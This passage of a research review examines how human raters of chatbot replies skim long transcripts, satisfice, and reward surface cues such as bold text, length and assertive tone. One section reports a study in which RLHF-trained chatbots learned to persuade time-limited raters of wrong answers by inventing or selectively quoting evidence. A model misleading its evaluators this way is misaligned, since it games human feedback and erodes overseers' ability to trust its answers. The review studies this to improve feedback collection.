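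PreferRead shows where in a reply raters skip, but not whether they skip more when the reply or the transcript is longer. Suppose one group of raters always reads the first 70% of a reply, and another always stops after 100 words. Both groups would skip mostly near the end. But if the replies were four times as long, the first group would still read 70% of each reply, while the second would read only a quarter of the share it read before.

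Reading with a mouse also reveals only a small area at a time, which makes it harder to glance ahead for a heading or a table. Several participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down. Raters in the main study took more than 300 milliseconds per word, whereas Brysbaert's average works out at 252. When going back is slow, people may do it less or read more carefully the first time.

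Eye-tracking studies avoid blurring the text but have other limits. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people in a laboratory as they read pairs of replies and chose the one they preferred. They found that people read preferred and rejected replies differently, as in PreferRead. However, they used only replies that fit on the screen, so the study doesn't show what people do with longer ones.

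In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), 59 crowdworkers asked chatbots at least three questions about a topic and judged the answers while a webcam estimated where they were looking. Some replies were long enough to need scrolling. On average, people paid most attention to the early part of a reply. They reached the end of short replies quickly and went back over them. With longer replies, they moved forward more slowly and spent more of their time on the early part.

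This comes closer to measuring an effect of length, but part of the difference comes from the plot, which rescales both the time on the page and the position in the reply to run from 0 to 1. Someone who reads every word at a steady speed and then types her next question will finish reading a short reply after a small part of the session, and a long reply after a much larger part of it. On the plot, she would seem to progress more slowly through the long reply even though she skipped nothing.

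Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and some barely read the reply at all. Chang and colleagues started with 83 workers and removed 24 after checking how much text their gaze covered and how well they summarised the conversation, so the data probably understate how much an unfiltered group would skip. People also read through the left-hand reply faster than the right-hand one.

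A model that used where people looked and pointed predicted their preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with about 55% for models that saw only the text. PreferRead had avoided webcams as too imprecise for tracking small eye movements. The two projects therefore have different weaknesses, which makes their shared finding that people pay less attention to the later parts of replies more convincing.

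### Beginnings and endings

The reading studies suggest that beginnings get more attention, but research on search engines suggests that endings can have more influence. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) reviews user studies in which later experiences affected people's satisfaction with a whole search session more than earlier ones did, a pattern called the recency effect. It also describes measures of search quality that account for this effect and that matched users' satisfaction better than the other measures compared.

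The two findings are compatible because skimming affects which parts of a text people see, while recency affects how much weight they give to what they have seen. People in a search session go through every query themselves, so they can't miss the last one the way a rater can miss the last paragraph of a reply.

The recency effect in search sessions may not come from memory either. The last query often determines whether the searcher found what she wanted, so she could reasonably give it more weight. A rater who judges a conversation by whether the chatbot solved the problem would have the same reason to give the ending more weight. To show that memory is responsible, researchers would need to change the order of events while keeping the outcome the same.

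Raters in PreferRead showed no preference for either the first or the second reply. This is some evidence against a recency effect, which would have led them to choose the second reply more often if they usually read it last. The evidence is limited because comparisons of 356 words put little strain on memory, and raters could go back to the other reply before choosing.

For long transcripts, the position of the judged text probably matters more than either effect on its own. A rater choosing between two final replies has to look at the end of the transcript, and she may also read the opening message to find out what the user wants. The turns in between, where the user mentioned her father, are the easiest to skip. A rater comparing two whole conversations doesn't have to look at the end, so she could lose interest partway through each and miss how they turned out. Both predictions are untested,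 because none of these studies placed the same decisive sentence at different points in a long transcript.

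## When raters settle for a good-enough answer

A rater can read every word of a transcript and still choose without much thought. She has to work out what the user wanted, remember the details that matter and check two replies against them, and she can do any of these carelessly. Survey researchers have studied this behavior, called satisficing, since the late 1980s. They seldom gave people as much to read as a long transcript, but some varied how much information people had to weigh before making a choice, and others varied how many questions people answered in a row.

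### Krosnick's theory

Krosnick (1991) set out the theory of satisficing in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys*. As Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019) explain in *Satisficing in Surveys*, answering a question takes four steps: understanding it, searching memory for relevant facts, combining them into a judgment, and choosing one of the available answers. Weak satisficing means going through all four steps less thoroughly, and strong satisficing means skipping at least one.

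Krosnick expected satisficing to rise with the difficulty of the task and to fall with the person's ability and motivation:

$$P(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1 \times \text{difficulty}}{(a_2 \times \text{ability}) \times (a_3 \times \text{motivation})}$$

The *a*'s are weights. Nothing keeps the fraction below 1, so it describes a tendency rather than a literal probability. Dividing by ability and motivation implies that difficulty does more harm when either is low. If all the weights and the ability are 1, and a longer transcript raises the difficulty from 1 to 3, the fraction rises by 2 for a rater whose motivation is 1, but only by 0.5 for a rater whose motivation is 4.

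The theory concerns surveys, so the last column of this table is an extrapolation:

| Form | What survey respondents do | What a rater might do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Choose the first acceptable answer on a list | Settle on the first reply because it seems fine, and read the second less closely |
| Weak | Agree with whatever a question asserts | Accept a reply's claim about what the user said earlier |
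| Strong | Give every item in a block the same rating | Mark every preference as "slightly better" |
| Strong | Answer "don't know" | Call the two replies equally good, if the form allows it |
| Strong | Pick an answer at random | Click on either reply |

Random clicking favours neither reply in the long run, but some other shortcuts can consistently favour one kind of reply. The raters in PreferRead showed no sign of random clicking, though they had little to read.

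Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles on survey quality from 1987 to 2015. Of the 78 that examined task difficulty, 58 (74%) reported a significant effect on the quality of people's answers. The share was 68% for motivation and 61% for ability. They found less support for the idea that the three factors multiply each other's effects. Only half of the 64 articles that looked at more than one factor reported that the effect of one depended on another.

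These percentages show how often an effect was statistically significant, not how large it was, and journals may prefer to publish significant results. In these articles, difficulty mostly meant things like question format or whether people answered online or by phone. The review therefore supports the general idea that harder tasks produce worse answers, but it doesn't show how much extra reading it takes to make answers worse.

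A long transcript and a long rating session should lead to satisficing by different routes. The transcript makes a single judgment harder, even if it is the first of the day. The session wears down motivation, even if every item is short. A break may help a tired rater, but when she comes back, a 2,800-word comparison still has 2,800 words. (Paying a fixed fee per item gives her a reason to hurry in both cases.)

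### More information in each choice

The best experiments on longer items come from political science. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two invented profiles, such as two candidates for office. A table describes the profiles, with one row per attribute, and the researchers fill it in at random. *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) tested how many rows people can cope with.

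Adding rows to a table can change people's choices even if they read everything. If a table gives a candidate's party but not her position on health care, voters may use the party as a clue to her position. Once the table states the position, the party matters less to them, even though they are paying as much attention as before.

To keep this effect out of their results, Bansak and colleagues first tested which attributes could serve as filler. They showed 2,489 people four core facts about a candidate: her party, her age, and her positions on health care and same-sex marriage. They then asked these people to guess other facts, such as the name of her elementary school. An attribute qualified as filler only if no core fact shifted the guesses by more than 7 percentage points, and 5 of the 16 attributes qualified. In the second stage, participants made 15 choices between pairs of Senate candidates.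 Everyone saw the four core rows, plus a randomly assigned number of filler rows. For the longest tables, the researchers added untested filler that seemed just as unrelated.

They then measured how much each core attribute affected people's choices, averaged over everything else in the two profiles. An effect of 0.198 for shared party means that people were 19.8 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate if she belonged to their own party. When the two candidates came from different parties, this means people chose their own party's candidate 69.8% of the time instead of 50%. If people stop paying attention and choose at random, the effect shrinks towards zero.

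Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the effect of shared party was 0.198 without filler and at least 0.147 in all 12 groups that saw filler, some of which had up to 35 extra rows. The effect fell by at most about a quarter, and the true drop was probably smaller because 0.147 is the lowest of a dozen noisy estimates. On a second online panel, the effect of party fell by a similar amount, from 0.197 to 0.146. The effect of sharing the candidate's position on health care fell more, from 0.146 without filler to 0.090 with 25 filler rows.

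In a second experiment, 3,307 participants chose between hotel rooms, and the filler rows described features people might care about, such as the material of the pillows. An ocean view had an effect of 0.175 without filler, 0.141 with six filler rows and 0.082 with 18. The penalty for charging for internet access fell from 0.303 to 0.131.

Bansak and colleagues had expected a steeper decline for the hotels, because participants had to weigh the new information. They attribute the decline to satisficing but consider it modest. With six filler rows, more than most studies in their field would add, each effect was still at least two thirds of its original size. The effects shrank at about the same rate, so a researcher would still rank the attributes in the same order.

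### How much of the hotel decline is satisficing?

The hotel figures would fall even if every participant read every row. An ocean view often determines the choice when a table has four rows, but when it has 22, a room with a dull view can be better in many other ways.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of this dilution. Imagine a guest who gives each room points for every feature, adds them up and takes the room with more points. An ocean view is worth *b* points more than a mountain view. Without filler, everything else that influences the choice makes the gap between the two totals vary with a standard deviation of *s*, and each of *k* filler rows adds a variance of *v*. If the gap follows a normal curve, the effect of the view is

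$$E(k) = \Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{s^2 + k v}}\right) - \frac{1}{2}$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. The measured effect of 0.175 without filler implies that *b* is about 0.454*s*. Now suppose that every filler row matters to the guest exactly as much as the view does. Two rooms differ in view half the time, so *v* is *b*²/2, or about 0.103*s*².

| Filler rows | Effect of an ocean view in the experiment | Effect for the fully attentive guest |
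|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 6 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| 18 | 0.082 | 0.106 |

Under this assumption, dilution alone would account for the whole decline at six rows and about three quarters of it at 18. The assumption probably overstates the effect of dilution, since most people presumably care less about pillow material than about an ocean view. Participants also rated each room, and Bansak and colleagues found a very similar decline in the ratings, which is some evidence that dilution isn't the only cause. If guests simply added up points, an ocean view would raise a room's rating by the same amount however long the table was, unless they compressed the longer list's total to fit the same rating scale. So satisficing may well explain part of the hotel decline, but we can't attribute the whole fall from 0.175 to 0.082 to it.

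The Senate result is easier to interpret, because an attentive voter has little reason to let a candidate's famous relative outweigh party. However, one kind of satisficing could go undetected. A voter who looks only at the party row is taking a shortcut that requires very little effort, yet party has the largest possible effect on her choices. A stable party effect therefore shows that people still used the party row, but not that they weighed the rest of the table as carefully as before. Not everyone can have taken this shortcut, since the candidates' positions on the two issues also continued to matter.

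### From tables to transcripts

Long transcripts contain both kinds of filler. A good rater can disregard pleasantries and repeated explanations, as with the famous relatives in the Senate experiment, but should take each further requirement from the user into account, as with the hotel features. If a user makes eight requests instead of two, each should usually count for less in the overall judgment. So if raters give less weight to a particular request in longer transcripts, a researcher would need to rule out dilution before calling them careless.

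Filler is much easier to ignore in a table than in a conversation. The rows have labels, so a voter who cares about party can find that row without reading the others. A rater usually has to read a sentence to tell that it's irrelevant. The tables were also short. The largest had 39 rows for two candidates, and its 78 entries, mostly a few words each, probably totaled a few hundred words. The average comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference has about a thousand words.

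Another difference is that the two replies share a history. Each row of a conjoint table describes the two profiles separately, so a person who ignores a row loses one point of comparison, but a rater who ignores part of the history may misjudge the points she does compare. If she misses the message about the father who can't climb stairs, she might count a quiet third-floor room in the guesthouse's favour. The conjoint participants were also reporting their own tastes, so they couldn't be wrong in this way.

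The Senate experiment is therefore probably a best case. It shows that people can keep using a few important facts among many irrelevant ones when the layout makes the important ones easy to find. Raters who have to find them in several thousand words of prose could do much worse.

### More choices in each session

The evidence on longer sessions is mixed. Bansak and colleagues found similar robustness in a companion study, in which 4,921 Mechanical Turk workers each made 30 choices between presidential candidates. The tables had 4 to 20 rows, and each worker saw the rows in the same order throughout. Belonging to a given party had an effect of 0.263 on the first choice, 0.238 on the second and 0.233 on the thirtieth. The effect of the candidate's education on the same three choices was 0.186, 0.152 and 0.140.

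Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second. Fatigue should build up more gradually, so people seem to have quickly found a routine and stuck to it. The routine may have included skipping rows, which is easy when the rows always appear in the same place. A rater has to find her way around each new transcript, and could tire sooner.

Questionnaire studies give more reason for concern. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and compared answers to early and late questions. People answered the later questions faster and more uniformly. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) add that people in this experiment skipped more questions near the end and wrote shorter answers to open ones. Practice might explain the faster answers, but not the skipped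 questions.

Other researchers are less sure that length does much damage. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, cites older studies that found more measurement error in questions near the end, but considers the effect of length in web surveys less certain. *Surely Shorter is Better?* compares 50-minute and 35-minute versions (both lengths approximate) of the European Social Survey that people in Austria filled in on their own in 2021. The shorter version had a slightly higher response rate, which the researchers present as the exception in a comparison that also covered data quality. But even the shorter version was long, so respondents may have tired of both.

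All of these surveys took less than an hour. An average reader would need about two hours just to read ten comparisons of 2,800 words each.

### Repeating the same label

When a rating project lasts for months, raters gradually losing interest can be a bigger worry than tiredness in one sitting. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Nearly all the labels were positive, negative or neutral. The students trained on 65 tweets, then labelled seven batches of 500, most of them between March and May.

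Agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This measure assumes that a person labelling by chance would use every label equally often. Over the same period, the students gave the same label to more tweets in a row. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement was at its lowest. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a shift to autopilot.

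A careful annotator would produce runs too. If the tweets come in random order and label *i* applies to a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of them, the average run length is about

$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

The finished dataset is roughly 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. The runs in the later batches were therefore only a little longer than we would expect from someone who considered every tweet. A student who had come to see 60% of tweets as neutral, 35% as negative and 5% as positive would have an average run of 1.9 even if she considered every one. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare each student's runs with the mix of labels that student used in the same batch.

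The students' faster pace doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. Their median time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement hardly changed. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and distinguished negative from neutral tweets in the same way. Deadlines and tests spread the later batches over more days.

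A kappa of 0.98 is remarkably high for a task in which that line is often unclear. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but people who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting in the same room and talking. The early batches also had the shortest gaps and the freshest annotators, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the gap from the effect of a long project.

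Agreement barely changed with tweet length, as kappa fell only from 0.77 for tweets of 4 to 6 tokens (words or parts of words) to 0.73 for those of 16 or more. We can infer very little from this about transcripts, which can be hundreds of times longer.

Satisficing can make data look better than it is. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, a study of university students and paid respondents, tested the prediction that people who satisfice would seem more consistent than they really are, and its title states the result. If all three students had chosen "neutral" whenever they lost interest, they would have agreed more often as the project went on. Their agreement fell, so if they were satisficing, they can't all have been repeating the same label at the same time.

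### Workers who stay careful for months

The main evidence against a steady decline comes from a study of Mechanical Turk workers. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed workers who labelled images over three to nine months. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 97.9% to 96.6%, for workers who wrote short descriptions of images, and from 88.4% to 87.5% for those who wrote questions and answers about images. For workers who checked whether such questions and answers were correct, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 89.0% while they got about 25% faster.

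These workers had very little to read, and the checkers spent only three or four seconds on each item. The analysis also leaves out everyone who completed fewer than 100 tasks, which removed about three quarters of the people who wrote descriptions and 95% of the checkers. Workers who became bored or careless early on may have left before they reached 100.

The accuracy scores also miss a kind of satisficing that Hata and colleagues found. Some workers ended up writing sentences so general that they fitted almost any picture, and other workers marked these sentences as correct because they were true. The researchers measured how often people reused the same pairs of words, and on that basis classed about 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers as satisficers. A rater could similarly choose the more detailed reply every time, and many of her choices would look reasonable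 individually.

Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers do only enough for their work to pass. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a standard of either 96% or 70% correct on planted test questions. Some workers could see their score and the standard, and the rest learned only whether their work had passed. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, including the one that knew 70% was enough, with no significant differences between them.

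The strict standard did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it. A developer who sets a stricter standard for long transcripts might lose raters without making the remaining ones read more carefully. This could still improve the data if the careless raters were the ones who left.

Workers' accuracy was so stable that Hata and colleagues could predict a person's accuracy at the end of the project from their first five tasks. The average error was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 when they used the overall average as the prediction for everyone. A developer could try to pick reliable raters in the same way, but the first five tasks would have to include some long transcripts, because someone who is careful with items that take three seconds may be less careful with one that takes 12 minutes.

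## Whether length makes tone and formatting count for more

A rater relies on a surface cue when she judges a reply by a feature she can see without reading closely, such as its level of detail, tone, length, bold text, headings or lists. Plenty of research shows that people favour replies with some of these features, but that doesn't show that the preference is stronger in longer transcripts. A rater might like bold text as much after 3,000 words of conversation as after 30. To find out, researchers have to measure the effect of the same cue at different transcript lengths, and few have done so.

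### Why cues might matter more in long transcripts

The main reason to expect an effect of length comes from research on persuasion. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, proposed that people are persuaded by two basic routes. They either think through the arguments (the central route) or rely on simple cues, such as who is speaking (the peripheral route).

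In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students a magazine advertisement that gave either strong or weak arguments for a product and had either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsing it. The quality of the arguments made more difference to students who felt involved with the product, and the endorsers made more difference to those who didn't.

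A 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo is more relevant to long replies because it varied the number of arguments as well as their quality and the reader's involvement. According to *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985), people who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Wood and colleagues add that argument quality should have little effect on such people, since noticing a weak argument often takes careful reading.

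In that experiment, length was the cue. The result suggests that people who read less closely are more impressed by long messages, but not that long messages make people read less closely. That second claim depends on another part of the theory, which is that people take the central route only if they have both the motivation and the ability to process the message (*A Normative And Empirical Approach*, 2002). Involvement affects motivation. A long transcript with a five-minute limit would reduce ability, because even a conscientious rater can't weigh sentences she has no time to read.

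In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, a thesis that reviews the experiments statistically, Stiff describes the limitations of the two-route model and prefers one in which people's capacity for attention is elastic. If people can give a task more attention when it demands it, they may be able to process arguments and cues together, and a longer transcript wouldn't necessarily shift them from arguments to cues.

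### A regression that separates the explanations

Suppose raters choose between replies *A* and *B* after conversations of different lengths. A researcher could fit this model to their choices:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = a + bQ + cS + dQL + eSL$$

*Q* is how much better *A* is than *B*, perhaps as judged by experts with unlimited time. *S* is how much more of the cue *A* has, such as extra bold text, and *L* is the length of the transcript. The constant *a* is any general preference for *A*'s position. After collecting terms, quality has a weight of *b* + *dL* and the cue has a weight of *c* + *eL*.

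A positive *c* means that raters favour the cue even when the transcript is very short. A positive *e* means that the cue has more effect on choices as transcripts get longer, and a negative *d* means that quality has less. If *d* is negative and *e* is zero, raters like formatting no more than before, but it still becomes more important relative to quality:

$$\text{relative weight of the cue} = \frac{c + eL}{b + dL}$$

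For example, let *b* be 1 and *c* be 0.4, and measure *L* in thousands of words. Suppose that one reply is one unit better and the other has one unit more formatting. With almost no history, 65% of raters choose the better reply. The table shows three possible results at 3,000 words.

| Situation | Raters choosing a better, plainer reply over a worse, formatted one | Raters choosing the formatted reply when both are equally good |
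|---|---|---|
| Almost no history | 65% | 60% |
| 3,000 words, quality counts for less (*d* = −0.2, *e* = 0) | 50% | 60% |
| 3,000 words, formatting counts for more (*d* = 0, *e* = 0.2) | 50% | 73% |
| 3,000 words, both count for less (*d* = −0.2, *e* = −0.08) | 56% | 54% |

The better reply loses the same amount of support in the second and third rows, but for different reasons, which a researcher can tell apart only by including pairs of equally good replies. If the developer removed all formatting, 73% of raters would choose the better reply in the third row, but only 60% would in the second, because those raters would still miss much of the difference in quality.

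The last row shows what happens if more raters click at random. Both weights shrink by the same proportion, so formatting matters no more relative to quality than before. A negative *e* doesn't rule out a growing reliance on cues, because the relative weight of formatting still rises if the weight of quality falls faster.

### Tone, length and layout

Most research on surface cues estimates something like *c*. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied assertive tone by giving chatbots hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Each output responded to a single request, such as one for a product description or a how-to guide, with no conversation before it. Crowdworkers marked whether each output contained factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the outputs more carefully themselves.

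Crowdworkers missed errors, and they missed more when the tone was assertive. They thought the cautious outputs had more factual errors than outputs with no special instruction, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Hosking and colleagues suggest that cautious outputs had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

Besides changing tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of outputs that refused the request from 3.5% to 24%, so the main analysis leaves out refusals. Comparing crowdworkers with the researchers on the same outputs partly controls for changes other than tone, though the researchers acknowledge that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, which could mean that people reward assertiveness or that they perceive good answers as more assertive.

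The cleanest evidence on length comes from a randomised experiment on peer reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues took ten reviews from a machine-learning conference and made a padded version of each. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out multiple-choice answers that were already on the form. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding useful content.

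Each of 458 reviewers and senior reviewers rated one version of one review. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, even though the raters were experts in the field. The increase was largest for coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, perhaps because a repeated summary makes a section look complete. However, no rater saw both versions, and one comparing them side by side might have noticed the repetition.

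Padding increased both the cue and the amount of reading, so the experiment can't show whether length would count for more in a longer task. To estimate *e*, Goldberg and colleagues would have had to vary the length of something else the raters read, such as the paper under review.

#### Style in public votes

Some websites let visitors send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply, which provides far more data than an experiment but less control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the team behind the best-known site, Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley–Terry model it used to rank chatbots. For each style feature, such as length, it calculated a relative difference:

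$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

LMSYS measured relative length as the difference in tokens between two replies divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.33 if the replies have 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. After LMSYS put the features on a common scale, the coefficient for length was 0.249, so one more unit of relative length on that scale raised the odds of winning by about 28%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Lists therefore seem to get much of their apparent advantage from appearing in longer replies.

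Adjusting for all four features moved some chatbots several places in the rankings. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the same analysis. Replies with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the model accounted for length, formatting and which chatbot wrote each reply, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.0285, compared with 0.2381 for length. So most of the raw advantage must have come from other traits these replies shared. Both analyses are observational, and LMSYS warns that longer replies may win partly because they are better.

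Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) comes closer to the situation of a rater facing a shared history. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, periodically asked users of its chat application to compare two replies in the middle of an ongoing conversation. The left-hand reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (The remainder includes ties.)

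Users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, even after the analysis accounted for length and formatting. Scale AI suspects that people associate a longer wait with more careful work. This looks more like a mental shortcut than a preference for headings does, because waiting doesn't itself benefit users. However, slower models may also have been better in ways the analysis didn't measure. Scale AI didn't compare the effects early and late in conversations, which would have tested *e*.

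#### Raters with three minutes and a long passage

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, were given a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers. A chatbot had chosen one answer and argued for it. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. If 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, an average reader could read about a fifth of the passage in that time.

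The raters were wrong in 42.9% of cases before the chatbot was trained on human feedback and in 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than chance. Training hardly improved the chatbot's accuracy but made it more convincing. On questions that it got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a different reward model, based on Chatbot Arena votes, the raters' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%.

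Wen and colleagues' study can't show how much the long passage contributed, because they didn't vary its length or the time limit. The passage may have mattered, since a rater who can't read it has little to go on except the argument. But raters can also become easier to mislead without a long text. In the study's programming task, which had no 5,000-token passage, 10 computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, and the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

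The misleading arguments also relied on more than tone. Raters reported that the chatbot had invented evidence or selected only the evidence that suited its answer. Raters can notice a confident tone immediately, but a false quotation looks like real evidence until they search the passage for it. In a regression, made-up quotations would probably lower the weight on quality, because raters would not notice that the quotations made the answer worse.

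### Votes after one turn and after several

The most direct comparison of short and long conversations suggests that bold text counts for less in longer ones. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot comparison site. Users can continue with both chatbots for several turns before voting, and about 11% of the votes came after more than one turn.

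One standard deviation more bold text raised a chatbot's odds of winning by 30.1% in votes after one turn and by 7.4% in votes after several. If two chatbots were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more bold text would win about 57% of votes after one turn and 52% after several. If *L* is 0 for one turn and 1 for several, *e* is −0.191 for bold text.

Other cues changed less:

| Feature | Increase in odds of winning after one turn | After several turns |
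|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 30.1% | 7.4% |
| Headings | 11.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Code blocks | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Emoji | 2.4% | 6.0% |

The change for lists could easily be due to chance. Emoji had a slightly larger effect in longer conversations, so *e* may differ from one cue to another. When Zilinskas and colleagues also accounted for length and language, the effect of bold text still fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%. The effect of length fell from 10.9% to 7.7%, but this change was not statistically significant.

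These voters had written the prompts and seen the replies arrive one at a time, unlike a third-party rater who opens a long transcript for the first time. After several turns, they had also had more chances to see how good each chatbot was. This could make quality count for more and bold text for less, while an outsider with the same transcript might skip most of that evidence. The users had also chosen to continue, and people who keep questioning two chatbots may be more careful than those who vote right away.

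The counting method could also explain part of the decline. Zilinskas and colleagues added up the bold phrases in all of each chatbot's replies and used the raw difference between the two totals. Ten extra bold phrases stand out in one short reply but are less noticeable across five. If voters respond to how heavily formatted the text looks, each extra phrase should have less effect in a longer conversation, even if formatting impresses them just as much. The relative difference that LMSYS used would reduce this problem.

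Another pattern in the votes calls for the same caution. Extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% when the answers were shorter than the median of 691 tokens, but by only 6.3% when they were longer. Three hundred more tokens double a 300-token answer but add only a fifth to a 1,500-token one, so we would expect diminishing returns even from raters who read everything.

Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, showed the opposite pattern. One standard deviation more variety raised the odds by 4.5% for shorter answers and 16.5% for longer ones. Zilinskas and colleagues note that people have to read a text to notice its vocabulary, so this is some evidence that voters were still reading the longer answers. The measure may also pick up technical terms and specific detail, which could make an answer better.

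#### Comparisons in the middle of a conversation

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has found signs that an earlier conversation can introduce new biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two chatbots. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), people in these comparisons favoured the reply on the left and chatbots from the same company as the chatbot that wrote the earlier turns. Arena now corrects its rankings for both biases but doesn't give their size in the changelog.

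Adding *fL* to the regression above would let it capture a preference for the left-hand reply that grows with length. We would expect such a preference if people settle for the first reply that seems acceptable. On Compar:IA, by contrast, left-hand replies won 49.9% of votes. Length may not explain the difference from Arena's experiment, though. Visitors to Compar:IA generally come to compare chatbots, while the people in Arena's experiment were in the middle of a chat when the comparison appeared and may have wanted to continue it. Their prompts were also longer and harder than usual.

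The preference for the same company is also ambiguous. Users might favour a familiar style without reading closely, or a chatbot from the same company might continue the conversation more smoothly. Arena could learn more by comparing votes after two earlier turns with votes after twenty.

Even with such a comparison, replies in longer conversations tend to differ from those in shorter ones. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes simulated chats in which the user revealed a request bit by bit. The chatbots' final answers tended to be 20% to 300% longer than when they received the whole request at once, partly because they had made wrong assumptions in earlier attempts. In an analysis of existing conversations, an effect of reply length could therefore look like an effect of transcript length. Choosing the longer reply could also be a worse shortcut late in a conversation,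 if the extra text is left over from earlier mistakes.

### When style is part of quality

Headings help a user find what she needs in a 2,000-word reply but clutter a 40-word one. Raters who reward formatting more in longer texts may therefore be judging correctly. If experts counted useful formatting as part of *Q*, some of the apparent effect of *S* would disappear.

The Compar:IA votes offer some support for this view. More code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning for programming requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing requests, as if people rewarded them where they were useful. The researchers sorted the requests with simple keyword rules that they hadn't validated. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with seven tests of ability. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven, for example from 0.717 to 0.703 on a broad index of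 AI capability. None of these changes was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the adjustment brought the rankings closer to ability.

Even a cue with no value in itself can help a rater who has little time. Suppose experience has taught her that a reply with a cue advantage of *S* is better by *ρS* on average, and that true differences vary around this average with variance *τ*². Her own reading suggests a difference of *x*, with an error variance of *σ*². If both kinds of variation follow normal curves, her best estimate is

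$$\hat{q} = \frac{\tau^2 x + \sigma^2 \rho S}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

When *τ*² is 1 and *σ*² is 0.25, her reading gets a weight of 0.8 and the expectation based on the cue gets 0.2. If she has to skim a long transcript and *σ*² rises to 1, each gets a weight of 0.5. A sensible rater would then show a negative *d* and a positive *e*. She would still do better than if she ignored the cue, as long as the cue predicts quality.

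Wen and colleagues trained a chatbot that became more convincing without becoming much more accurate. A persuasive argument therefore became a worse sign of a correct answer, and a rater who trusted persuasiveness as much as before would make more mistakes.

#### Separating merit from shortcut

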